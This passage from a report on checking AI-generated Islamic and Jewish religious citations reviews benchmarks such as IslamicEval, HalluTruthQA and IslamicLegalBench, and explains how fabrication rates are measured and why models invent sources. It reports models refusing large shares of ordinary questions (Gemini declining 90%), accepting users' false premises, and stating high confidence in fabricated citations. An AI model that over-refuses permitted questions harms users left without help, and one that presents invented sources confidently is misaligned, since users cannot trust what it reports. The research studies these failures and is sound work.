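Transmitters often passed on the meaning of a saying in slightly different words, so a quotation counts as altered only if its wording matches no recorded version. For example, Anas's version of the warning about lies (no. 108 in al-Bukhari) includes the word for "deliberately", which al-Zubayr's version (no. 107) omits. An answer that leaves the word out could therefore be quoting al-Zubayr correctly. The difference matters to anyone asking whether the warning covers honest mistakes.

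Scholars grade a hadith together with its chain of transmission, so the same saying can be sound through one chain and weak through another. A grader who finds a scholar calling it weak should check which chain he was discussing.

A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for a hadith than for a Quranic verse, but it is still evidence. The six collections that Sunnis treat as most authoritative do not contain every hadith. Ahmad ibn Hanbal's *Musnad* and the works of al-Tabarani and al-Bayhaqi contain many others. If searches of several large databases, with varied wording, find nothing close, the grader can apply the medieval rule that a hadith recorded in no book is a forgery.

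### One hadith under two numbers

Suppose an answer says that the Prophet promised the reward of perpetual fasting to anyone who fasts Ramadan and then six days of Shawwal, the next month, and cites "Sahih Muslim 2614". This is the hadith in which al-Suli misread "six days" of the month as "a little" of it.

The grader looks up no. 2614 in Muslim's collection on Sunnah.com and finds a hadith about a man who walked through a mosque carrying arrows. The Prophet told him to hold them by the heads. The book and the number both exist, but the text is not about fasting, so the citation looks like an unsupporting one, as in the Purim case.

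Searching for the words finds the hadith under no. 1164 in the same collection. Sunnah.com follows the numbering of Muhammad Fu'ad Abd al-Baqi, a twentieth-century Egyptian editor, who gave a hadith and its parallel chains one number. Abdul Hamid Siddiqui's English translation numbers the parallels separately, so its count is much higher by the chapter on fasting, where the hadith is Book 6, no. 2614. Sunnah.com lists this older reference under the text, but its own Book 6 is about the prayers of travellers, so a citation that included the book number would have looked even worse.

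A grader should accept an unexpected hadith number only if an actual edition gives that number to that text. The citation is then accurate but leaves out the edition. If no edition uses that number for the text, the answer has misattributed a real hadith.

The remaining checks are on the content. Muslim's version comes from the Companion Abu Ayyub al-Ansari and says "six". Al-Tirmidhi also records the hadith and grades it fair and sound, but mentions that some critics doubted the memory of one transmitter, Sa'd ibn Sa'id. The text supports the claim that fasting the six days earns a great reward, but not that the fast is compulsory. Not all jurists recommend it, since Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, disapproved and said he had never seen a scholar keep it.

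### A jurist's book, a fatwa or a responsum

Rulings are the hardest to check because there is no complete collection to search. The grader can use library catalogues and lists of the author's writings to find out whether a work exists. A matching title is not enough, because works from different schools can share one. *Al-Mabsut*, for example, is the title of both a Hanafi manual by al-Sarakhsi and a Shi'i one by al-Tusi.

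Volume and page numbers work for only one edition. Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni* has been printed in ten volumes and in fifteen, so a reference to volume 12 may be correct even though the ten-volume edition has no such volume. Searching by chapter heading helps, since a passage on ablution will be in the chapter on purity in any edition. Responsa are easier to find because they have their own numbers, which usually stay the same when a book is reprinted.

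Once the grader has the page, they need to work out whose opinion it gives. Ibn Qudama often sets out the views and arguments of other schools before defending his own, so a sentence from his book may state a position he rejects. A posek also presents someone else's views when he quotes the letter he is answering. The grader also needs to read the question that a responsum answers, because a ruling for a sick person or a wartime shortage may not apply in other circumstances.

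Many rulings are hard or impossible to look up. HebrewBooks, a free online archive, has scans of tens of thousands of rabbinic books, but text searches of old scans are unreliable. Other volumes exist only on paper, and some have no subject index. Rabbis and muftis also answer by letter, by telephone or in person, and students may pass on unprinted answers. Fatwa websites renumber their pages or take them down. Failing to find such a ruling is therefore weak evidence that a model invented it.

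A precise citation is easier to disprove than a vague one. Reisman needed only to open *Igrot Moshe* at the number given. If the answer had credited the opinion to Feinstein without a reference, even a search of all his books could not have ruled out that he gave it orally. A grader checking an opinion with no reference should record where he looked, so that the next grader does not repeat the search.

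### Programs that compare quotations with the text

For the Quran and hadith, a program can do part of this work. The main test so far is *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025), a shared task, or open competition, in which organisers publish data and teams submit programs. The organisers gave six models 251 questions on Islamic topics and asked for evidence from the Quran and hadith, which produced 1,506 answers. Specialists in Arabic and Islamic studies marked every passage presented as a verse or a hadith, labelled it correct or incorrect, and wrote out the correct text or noted that there was none. The competition used 150 of these answers for development and 312 for the final test.

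Five teams took part, though not all of them did every step. The last column of the table gives the score of a program that always returns the same answer.

| Step | Teams with results | Best score | Score without any effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the quotations | 5 | 90.06% (Burhan AI) | 36.17%, by marking nothing |
| Judging each as correct or incorrect | 3 | 89.82% (TCE) | 70.00%, by calling all of them correct |
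| Correcting the incorrect ones | 2 | 68.18% (HUMAIN) | 67.52%, by saying that none can be corrected |

The score for spotting is an F1, which falls when a program misses quotations or marks ordinary text as a quotation. The other two scores are accuracy.

Correction was by far the hardest step, and the winner barely beat a program that always answered "no correction exists". That program's score shows that the specialists could not identify the intended text for about two thirds of the incorrect quotations in the test. Both teams corrected hadith better than verses (HUMAIN scored 75.74% on hadith and 62.21% on verses), although Mubarak and colleagues write that systems did consistently better on verses. Perhaps "no correction exists" was the right answer more often for hadith because more of the incorrect ones had no original.

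The programs that judged quotations best looked them up in the source texts. TCE's program searched the Quran for verses that shared words with the quotation, and the hadith for texts that shared short strings of letters. It then used a language model to compare the quotation with the matches, word for word for verses and more loosely for hadith. Fixed rules did poorly even at spotting quotations. One team trained its program on verses and hadith set between stock phrases such as "God Almighty said" and "Narrated by al-Bukhari", and the program scored 66.97%.

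IslamicEval defines errors more strictly than a grader should in some ways and more loosely in others. It counted an incomplete verse or hadith as incorrect, although jurists often quote only the phrase they need. It also counted wrong vowel signs as errors, and its annotators took the correct text of the Quran from a single website, so a verse in another canonical reading might have been marked wrong. But the annotators did not check verse or hadith numbers, or whether a quotation was relevant to the question. ChatGPT-4o's citation of 58:14–15, in the WS-DL post, would have passed because the text under it was a real verse from another sura. The test therefore covers the third of the five questions well but covers little of the second and fifth. Only one specialist annotated each answer, so some labels may be wrong.

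The strictness also affects the figures for individual models. The share of correct verses ranged from 4.77% for Llama-3.1-8B to 84.06% for ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-focused model. For hadith, the range was 0.53% to 63.17%. All the models the organisers name are small. Where the figures are low, some of the verses marked wrong may be real ones that a model cut short.

A second competition under the same name tested how well programs find evidence. Given a question, they had to return passages that answer it from the Quran and from an abridgement of al-Bukhari with 2,254 hadith. Eight teams submitted results, and the best scored 0.3351 on a scale where 1 means that the right passages always come first. Three human specialists also independently judged whether each passage answered the question. Their agreement was 0.283 for the Quran and 0.235 for hadith, where 0 is the level expected by chance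 and 1 is perfect. They graded on four levels, from a direct answer to irrelevant, which leaves more room to disagree than a yes or no. But this low agreement suggests that two qualified graders will often differ on whether a real passage supports a claim.

The 2026 edition fills some of these gaps. IslamicEval's *Call for Participation* describes a task in which programs separate each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, its chain and the source claimed for it, and judge each part. In another task, they decide whether the citation is relevant to the question.

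A checking program can also leave a quotation without a verdict. For the correction step in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin collected seven outputs from different language models for each quotation. Their program gave no answer when the models disagreed too much. It left 14% of the quotations unanswered and, on the rest, beat the competition's leading score. This result comes from the small development set. The method cannot catch an error that most of the models share, as they might with a popular misquotation.

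### Programs that judge an answer without looking anything up

Other researchers have tested whether a model can recognise a false answer using what it learned in training. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes their main resource, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers on four subjects, with 1,000 questions about Islam. Experts wrote the questions and checked the reference answers, and one Arabic-focused model, Fanar-1-9B, wrote the answers to be judged. An expert then marked every false passage and explained what was wrong with it. An answer with a single wrong detail was labelled "hallucinated", even if its main point was right.

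By this rule, 497 of the thousand Islamic answers contained an error. Of the false passages in them, 60.9% had wrong or missing support, such as a claim tied to the wrong verse or a statement credited to the wrong scholar. Across all four subjects, that share was 27.4%, and most errors were wrong facts. Invented sources are counted separately. A grader who only checks that a cited book exists would therefore miss Fanar's most common type of error in Islamic answers.

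In one example, the model had to name the sura with two places where the reader should prostrate. It correctly named *al-Hajj* but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The expert marked only the "29". The question assumes that both places count, but the schools differ on this, and Hanafis count only the first.

Reviewers' agreement with the experts' labels was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.80 for the exact type of error. But the reviewers were checking records the experts had already marked, which tends to raise agreement, and the experts had removed questions with more than one defensible answer.

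Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, report a competition based on this data. A program first decides whether Fanar's answer contains an error and then picks the correct answer from six options, five of which are plausible but false. The score is the average of two numbers:

Score = 0.5 × F1 for detecting errors + 0.5 × (answers with both decisions right ÷ all answers)

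The organisers allowed only models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and banned searching outside sources. They ran the programs themselves on questions that the teams had not seen. On the Islamic questions, the best of six teams scored 88.2% when its program was given the six options while judging the answer, and 85.9% when it was not. The organisers' baseline scored 66.2% and 62.8% in the same two settings.

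The winning program picks one option as the true one and, separately, the option closest to what Fanar wrote. If the two differ, it reports an error. This works well in a competition, where the true answer is always on the list of options, but a grader checking a real chatbot answer has no such list.

*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, August 2026) describes a program for the same task. Ziani further trained Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, on 43,400 question-and-answer pairs for detecting errors and 15,100 multiple-choice questions for finding the right answer. About half of the pairs contained an error. For 5,000 of them, Ziani took real fatwas and changed, added or removed words in the verses and hadith they quote, leaving the rest of the answer intact. These changes resemble the altered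 wording that graders find hardest to notice.

On 600 Islamic questions, the program labelled 93.5% of the answers correctly and chose the right option for 89.5%. Ziani reports a combined score of 0.912. The highest score among the models without extra training was 0.894, for Fanar judging its own answers, though on a slightly different measure. Ziani gives no score for Gemma 4 before the extra training, so the comparison does not show how much that training helped.

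These figures cannot be compared with the competition's, and they may be too high. Ziani gives credit for a correct option even when the program mislabelled the answer, but the organisers do not. Ziani also lists 600 HalluTruthQA questions among the training data and tests on 600 questions from the same dataset, without explaining how the two sets were kept apart. If they overlap, some of the test answers were in the program's training data.

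Ziani's examples of mistakes are more useful to a grader than the totals. In one, Fanar attributed a prayer from Quran 7:89 to the prophet Hud, but the speaker in that verse is Shu'ayb. The program accepted the attribution, presumably because the words suit any prophet arguing with his people. Someone who looked up the verse would have seen the mistake at once.

In another case the answer key was at fault. The question was which verse makes fasting compulsory, and the key gave 2:183, which says that fasting has been prescribed for believers. Fanar gave 2:185, which tells whoever is present in the month to fast. Ziani considers both defensible, so the program may have been right to accept the answer. Graders who work from a single reference answer will reject defensible answers like this one unless they read the verse the model cites.

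The program also sometimes detected an error and then repeated it. When Fanar named Anas ibn Malik as the last Companion to die, the program marked the answer as false but then chose an option that also named Anas. The answer key listed Abu al-Tufayl. A program may flag an answer because it has picked up signs of unreliable writing, without having the correct fact. Its warning is therefore a reason to look the answer up, and any correction it offers needs the same check as the original.

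### Why a hadith classifier cannot replace a lookup

Some researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort texts by patterns learned from examples, to separate genuine hadith from forged ones. The reported scores seem high enough to make searching unnecessary. *Pretrained Models Against Traditional Machine Learning for Detecting Fake Hadith* (2025) reports an F1 score of 99.94% for AraBERT, an Arabic language model, when the texts included their chains of transmission.

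The data explain much of that score. All 7,008 genuine hadith came from al-Bukhari's *Sahih*, and all 1,536 fake ones came from a list of rejected sayings on Dorar, so a program could do well by learning to recognise al-Bukhari's book. The texts from al-Bukhari open with long chains, and the researchers describe removing chains only from the genuine hadith, which suggests that the fake ones had few or none. If so, the program could score highly just by detecting whether a text has a chain. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 99.35% on the same texts. AraBERT still scored 98.23% without the chains, but the genuine and fake hadith came from different websites and different kinds of book.

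This experiment did not test the classifier on hadith written by a language model, which are in effect designed to defeat it, because the model learns the style of hadith from the same literature as the classifier. GPT-4o gave the saying it invented for Yılmaz a famous chain of real transmitters, the feature that marked a text as genuine in this data.

Classifiers can also reject real hadith. The same paper describes an earlier one that labelled a hadith as forged when its chain included transmitters missing from the training data. A sound report from a less common collection could easily get that label. In the 2025 dataset, "fake" also covers weak hadith, which scholars distinguish from forged ones and sometimes quote for moral encouragement.

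A classifier that judged style perfectly would still miss most of the faults a grader has to find. Changing "six" to "a little" doesn't change the style of the fasting hadith. The classifier also reads only the hadith's text, so it can't catch a wrong number, collection or grade. A search that finds the hadith gives the grader a page where they can compare the wording, the chain and the compiler's remarks with the answer. A classifier gives only a label, and the grader would still have to search for the hadith to check the label.

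## Measuring how often models fabricate religious sources

A figure such as "20% of answers contained a false source" depends on whether the tester counts citations or answers, which faults count, whether the model may search or decline to answer, who judges the result, and which books the judge can consult. Tests differ on all of these, so a reader can't compare their figures without checking how each test was done.

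### One set of answers, seven rates

Suppose a tester asks a model ten questions about religious law. The model declines two and answers eight, with five citations in each answer. A grader checks all forty citations and finds that two, in different answers, are fabricated. Six more are false in other ways, such as a misattributed opinion or a verse that does not support the claim. The eight false citations appear in five of the answers. The grader cannot find the jurists' rulings cited in four other citations and marks these as unverified. A sixth answer has no false citations but gives the wrong ruling.

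| What the tester counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations, out of all citations | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| The same, treating unverified citations as fabricated | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| False citations of every kind, out of all citations | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Answers with a fabricated citation, out of questions asked | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Answers with any false citation, out of questions asked | 5 of 10 | 50% |
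| The same, out of answers given | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Answers with a false citation or a wrong ruling, out of answers given | 6 of 8 | 75% |

All seven figures are correct, and researchers have published most of these kinds of figure as a "hallucination rate". A reader deciding whether to trust a single citation needs the rate per citation, while someone deciding whether to rely on whole answers needs the rate per answer, which rises with the number of citations. If each citation independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false citation.

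The method of averaging can change how models rank. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the articles of law that four commercial models cited in reply to 100 questions about Ukrainian law. The first reference list used for the check lacked 129 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 483 citations, or 27%, which makes Haiku the worst of the four models. The published score instead takes the share for each answer and then averages the answers, which lowers Haiku's missing share to 14.5% and makes it the best. The two figures differ because Haiku's missing citations were concentrated in answers with many citations.

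### Abstention, search and the choice of questions

A model can have a low fabrication rate because it often declines to answer. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to supply a reference missing from a passage in a medical or scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate in the study. When it named a reference, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Opus therefore gave users fewer fabricated references overall, but each reference it gave was more likely to be fabricated. Reports of either rate should include the share of questions the model declined.

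Search also affects how often models hallucinate. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier study of American legal research in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of questions when answering from memory, while two commercial tools that search legal databases hallucinated on 17% and 33%. Most of the tests described below had models answer from memory, so they may overstate the risk for someone whose chatbot looks sources up. They better reflect the risk for someone whose chatbot has no search tool or does not use it.

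Testers can also raise the error rate by choosing hard questions. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built a general Arabic test of 827 questions by trying candidates on several models, keeping those most likely to cause errors, and then adding others they had not tried. The error rate on such a set is weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary use. Rates also differ, though by less, when questions are not selected this way. Experts found errors in about 50% of Fanar's 1,000 Islamic answers in HalluTruthQA, but in 57% of the 600 on which Ziani tested a checking program.

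### When the reference collection has gaps

Ovcharov's main experiment shows how much a reported rate can depend on the list used to check citations. The list contained only provisions that Ukrainian courts had cited in the collected decisions, so it omitted any real article of law that none of those decisions mentioned. The first version drew on about 467,000 recorded citations. Ten weeks later, after a routine update of the same national register, the list drew on 331 million. The 400 answers and the program that extracted their citations did not change.

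| | First list | Enlarged list |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions in the list | 21,736 | 316,899 |
| Apparent fabrication, lowest to highest model | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Apparently best model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova Pro |

With the first list, models seemed to be much worse at family and labour law than at criminal law. The difference disappeared with the enlarged list, because the first collection had contained few court citations of the family and labour codes. Neither list could be used to rank the models, because with only 100 questions every difference between them could have been due to chance.

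Ovcharov also compared some of the flagged citations with a separate register of laws. The first list had flagged 54 different citations from a fifth system, which searches court decisions before answering, and all were real. The enlarged list flagged only four citations from the main comparison. Two were certainly fabricated, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. One was real, and the fourth may have been a repealed article.

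Gaps in the library used to check citations would hardly affect a test of Quranic verses, but they would matter for hadith and most of all for responsa and unpublished fatwas. If every responsum missing from the library were counted as fabricated, the measured fabrication rate would depend mostly on how complete the library was.

A tester can estimate how often the search misses real sources by running citations from reliable human rulings through it. If the search misses one in ten of those, it will probably miss a similar share of the real sources that a model cites.

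### IslamicLegalBench

IslamicLegalBench, published by Elmahjub and colleagues in February 2026, covers more schools of Islamic law than earlier test sets. One expert, an associate professor of law, surveyed 60 books and chose 38, written between the eighth century and the present. The books represent the four large Sunni schools, the smaller Zahiri school, and two Shi'i schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. The expert wrote 271 questions and answers from them. Under the expert's supervision, the team developed these into 749 items and set aside 31 as worked examples, which left 718 for testing.

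The books cover subjects such as contracts, family law and crime. The expert left out books that deal only with ritual, as well as books that circulate widely online, which models might have memorised. The questions are therefore probably harder than most questions people ask a chatbot about prayer or fasting.

The items fall into 13 tasks. The simplest are to name a book's author, school or century. Others are to identify the jurists an author mentions, list the conditions a contract must meet, or explain how two rules differ or why a rule exists. Nine models answered in English from memory, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. OpenAI's o3 model then compared each answer with the expert's and scored it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or declined.

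The table gives results, in per cent, for the runs with worked examples. The first two columns cover all 13 tasks. The next three each give the "hallucination" rate on one task, and the last gives the share of misleading questions that a model went along with.

| Model | Correct | "Hallucinated" | Naming jurists an author mentions | Listing conditions | Comparing rules | False premises accepted |
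|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 21 | 41 | 35 | 29 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 19 | 24 | 47 | 24 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 28 | 42 | 47 | 43 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 62 | 28 | 47 | 59 | 48 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54 | 34 | 53 | 68 | 48 | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49 | 38 | 54 | 65 | 48 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47 | 32 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 59 | 64 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 57 | 64 | 74 | 67 | 73 |

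The second column shows the share of answers that the test counts as hallucinations, not the share with an invented source. The test counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with any partly correct answer that contains something invented. The column therefore includes many errors unrelated to citations, such as an answer that gets a rule wrong without citing anything. It may also leave out some false citations, because a correct answer never counts as a hallucination, even if it contains a minor false detail.

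Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what conditions Abu Hanifa set, according to al-Quduri's manual, for a valid *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The expert's answer lists six. Claude's list included the availability of the goods and the place of delivery, and the judge marked both as hallucinated. But *al-Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi commentary by al-Marghinani, lists seven conditions from Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is the place of delivery, for goods that are costly to transport. So at least one of the two conditions marked as hallucinated is a rule that his school attributes to him. Ziani's example of the two verses on fasting has the same weakness, since the answer key accepted only one of them.

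The task closest to citation is naming the jurists whom an author mentions. In its 83 questions, models must determine, for example, whether a certain book's author reports another jurist's opinion on manufacturing contracts and, if so, whose. The hallucination rate ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 64% for the two weakest models. Claude declined 27% of these questions, far more than any other model, so its rate on the ones it answered was 33%. Many of these errors must be misattributions, in which the model names a jurist whom the author does not mention. But the rate also includes incorrect answers that the author mentions nobody, and it does not measure how often models invent books, because the question names the book.

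Every model also had difficulty listing conditions and comparing rules, which both require knowing what a particular book says. The models did better at explaining the reason for a rule. GPT-5 was correct 78% of the time on these explanations and 47% of the time on listing conditions. A model that explains a rule fluently and accurately may therefore still get the book's details wrong.

The overall figures also depend on how the team averaged them. They gave each task equal weight, although one has 267 questions and another has five. If every question counts equally, the published results give a hallucination rate of 41% instead of 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 17% instead of 21% for GPT-5. Most of the difference comes from the largest task, which asks whether a named book discusses a given topic. Llama could name a book's author only 21% of the time but answered 98% of these questions correctly,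 probably because the right answer was almost always yes.

Two experts in Islamic law graded 140 of the answers without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 on the scores and 0.72 on hallucination, and overall agreement including the judge was 0.816. This is good agreement for such material, but the sample came only from the seven harder tasks, so it excludes the questions about which jurists an author mentions. The judge also seems to have departed from its grading rule in places, since Grok-4 gave three incorrect answers on the 17 questions about legal maxims yet has a hallucination rate of zero for that task.

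The test is therefore good evidence that the leading models of 2025 often got the details of legal manuals wrong when answering from memory. It does not show how often they cite books or passages that do not exist. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and several developers have since released stronger ones.

### Questions built on a false premise

Users often get a source slightly wrong in their questions. Someone might ask where in al-Bukhari's collection the Prophet says to seek knowledge even in China, though the collection does not contain that saying. To test how models respond to such mistakes, Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with a false assumption. Fifteen gave a book the wrong school, fifteen the wrong author and fifteen the wrong century, and six changed a rule's conditions. One asked how *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, "the major Maliki work", illustrates Maliki methods,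 though the book is Hanafi. A model that accepts this assumption attributes whatever it then takes from the book to the wrong school.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only 4 of the 51 false premises, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44 (86%). According to the paper's summary, six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but its detailed results show five, and four in the runs without worked examples. Average acceptance was higher with the examples (41%) than without them (37%).

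The weaker models tended to accept more false premises, and the paper reports a correlation of −0.87 between acceptance and overall performance. Part of that correlation arises because the 51 questions also count towards the overall scores, so accepting a false premise lowers a model's score.

These questions are useful because a grader can trace the error to the user's question. If the user named the wrong author and the model repeated it, the citation is still a misattribution. A test made up only of neutral questions would miss this error, so a model's error rate could be much lower on that test than with users who misremember.

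### Worship and inheritance

FiqhQA, a test by Atif and colleagues (2025) summarised by Elmahjub and colleagues, uses questions closer to those ordinary worshippers ask. Its 960 questions and answers on acts of worship come from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law that covers the four large Sunni schools. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, with 46% of its answers correct in English and 28% in Arabic. It did better on Hanafi law (56%) than on Maliki law (37%), possibly because the Hanafi answers were more common in its training data.

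FiqhQA also recorded how often models declined to answer. GPT-4o answered more readily and gave more confident wrong answers. Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got 1% wrong. If both figures are shares of all the questions, Gemini answered about one question in ten, and about a tenth of those answers were wrong. A worshipper would get little help from it but would seldom be misled. In IslamicLegalBench, no model declined more than 4% of the questions overall. The two tests used different questions and models, so the difference is not evidence that models became less cautious.

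Like IslamicLegalBench, FiqhQA scores the ruling and not the source, so it can miss a model that supports the right ruling with an invented verse. Bouchekif and colleagues (2025) noticed this problem when they tested models on Islamic inheritance law. According to Ziani's summary of the study, some models made up Quranic verses to justify their answers, or attributed wording to the Quran that it does not contain. This was most common among the open-source models.

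Ziani does not count the inventions, so the study gives no rate. But they are revealing because the fixed shares of inheritance come mainly from three well-known verses (4:11, 4:12 and 4:176), so a model has very few to remember. Researchers often test inheritance with multiple-choice questions, where a model that picks the right share gets full marks whatever verse it quotes. To measure false citations, testers have to grade the justification separately.

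The case reports on Jewish law, such as Reisman's, yield no rate either.

### Rates for statutes and medical references

Tests in other fields include newer models and count nonexistent sources directly. In one, *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 33 models 500 questions from decided Thai court cases and checked every section of law the models cited against a collection of Thai statutes. The rates below are for answers from memory, as of November 2026.

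| Model | Cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The best models almost never invented a section. Of the 19,815 nonexistent citations from all 33 models, about four in five were to laws that do not exist, and the rest were to nonexistent sections of real laws. The count excludes citations that could not be verified using the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations. This avoids the error in the first Ukrainian list, but it also leaves out any regulations the models invented.

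A model can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. When the commercial models could search the statutes, only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited were among those the court had relied on, though many of the others came from the same laws and may have been relevant. A grader can therefore still have a great deal to check even when a model fabricates almost no citations.

The Quran is the obvious parallel to a numbered statute book, since it is short, fixed and widely copied. The Thai result makes it plausible that the best models of late 2026 rarely cite a verse number that does not exist. It is weaker evidence that they quote the Arabic correctly, because the Thai test checked section numbers and not wording.

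*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) found that models do not always cite a law accurately, even when it is short. The study used two data-protection laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has 99 articles and is widely discussed online, while the Saudi law has 43 and is newer and less widely discussed. Alrajeh asked three freely available models which article governs a given matter, such as sending data abroad, and allowed them to answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

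The models fabricated 0% to 6% of their answers to these direct questions on the European law and 60% to 77% on the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference, unlike in FiqhQA, where GPT-4o did much better in English. "Fabrication" here includes citing a real article that deals with something else, and two in five of the wrong articles were within three places of the right one. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of the fabricated citations.

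Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, just 55 of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between the European and Saudi laws is too wide for the small sample to explain. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models in IslamicLegalBench, correctly answered 94% of the direct questions about the European law and 7% of those about the Saudi law. If religious sources follow the same pattern, a model may cite famous verses and hadith correctly but be unreliable on a minor jurist's manual, which a test that used only famous texts would miss.

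Rabbinic responsa and works of Islamic law are more like scientific papers than a statute book, because there are a great many of them by many authors, and a reader needs the correct author, title and place. In the biomedical study, Topaz and colleagues found that models fabricated 55.4% of 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail checked. Across all the models, even when a response identified a real paper with a working identifier, the list of authors was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. The nearest religious equivalent would be a real responsum cited with the wrong volume or addressee.

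The biomedical rate would probably overstate fabrication in ordinary religious answers. The prompt told models to supply a full reference, while someone who asks about fasting may be satisfied with an answer that cites nothing. The models also had no web search, and in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team had removed was itself fabricated, so the published paper had no real source there either. However, Topaz and colleagues could look for each title in four large indexes. No comparable set of indexes covers responsa or fatwas, so a religious version of the study would leave many more citations unverified.

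In the Thai test, models available in the same month ranged from no invented sections to more than half, so a published average is a poor guide to any one of them. A user who wants a rate has to test the model they use on the kind of source they need, with a large sample. If a grader checks 100 citations and finds none fabricated, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level (assuming errors are independent). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 citations with no fabrications.

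## Why a model supplies a source it does not have

In Alrajeh's test, models fabricated few of the articles they cited from the well-known European data-protection law but most of those they cited from the newer Saudi one. The way developers train and test models partly explains this, and would do so even if raters had never preferred answers with many citations. Training text contains the general form of a reference thousands of times, but it may contain a particular reference once or never. Common tests also give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

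### Regular form and sparse memory

The first citation in the Purim case, *Igrot Moshe*, Orach Chayim, part 4, no. 64, shows how much of a citation a model could produce from the usual form alone. The steps below are only an illustration, because nobody recorded the probabilities behind that answer.

| Element | What narrows the choice | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| *Igrot Moshe* | Writers on modern Jewish practice cite it constantly | A handful of famous collections |
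| Orach Chayim | The book follows the four divisions of the *Shulchan Aruch*, and Purim belongs to this one | One |
| Part 4 | Orach Chayim has five parts in this book | Five |
| No. 64 | Part 4 has more than a hundred responsa | Over a hundred |

The first two elements need only general knowledge that many texts repeat. The last two depend on one particular responsum. If the training text often linked a certain responsum to the Purim meal, the model gives its number a high probability. If not, the probability spreads over many numbers, and the model outputs one of them, which the reader cannot tell from a remembered number. The model is unlikely to leave the number out, because in printed books a digit almost always follows "no." and authors hardly ever write that they have forgotten the number.

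This would also explain the kind of error Reisman found. The numbers in that part belong to real responsa, so a guessed number within the usual range matches a real responsum on a different subject, such as electricity on the Sabbath.

The form of a hadith is just as easy to learn. The chain of narrators that GPT-4o attached to its invented saying introduces many real hadith, so a model can learn the chain without learning any one of those hadith well.

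Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the overall distribution of text, whatever order the model writes in. They think it matters little that a model writes one token at a time, which commits it to finishing any reference it has begun, because people also produce one word at a time.

### Citation counts and accurate recall

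In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) tested how a model's memory for references depends on repetition. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, with the authors, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages of each. Niimi looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no paper.

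Outsiders cannot see how often a reference occurs in GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used the paper's citation count as a substitute. For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely each generated reference resembled the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in citations corresponds to a score about 0.2 higher.

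Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors improved earliest as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost never right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model gives a year when research on the topic was active, whichever paper it is citing.

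If the same is true of references to responsa, a model will often give the right posek and book but the wrong part or number, as it did for two of the three citations in the Purim case.

Some errors involved well-known work. Ian Goodfellow is the lead author of two heavily cited papers with almost identical titles, and GPT-4.1 credited his team with a third, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which does not exist. Niimi calls this memory interference, in which a model merges similar records. Scripture also has many similar passages, and the false verse that Gemini numbered 2:116 began with the opening words of 2:207.

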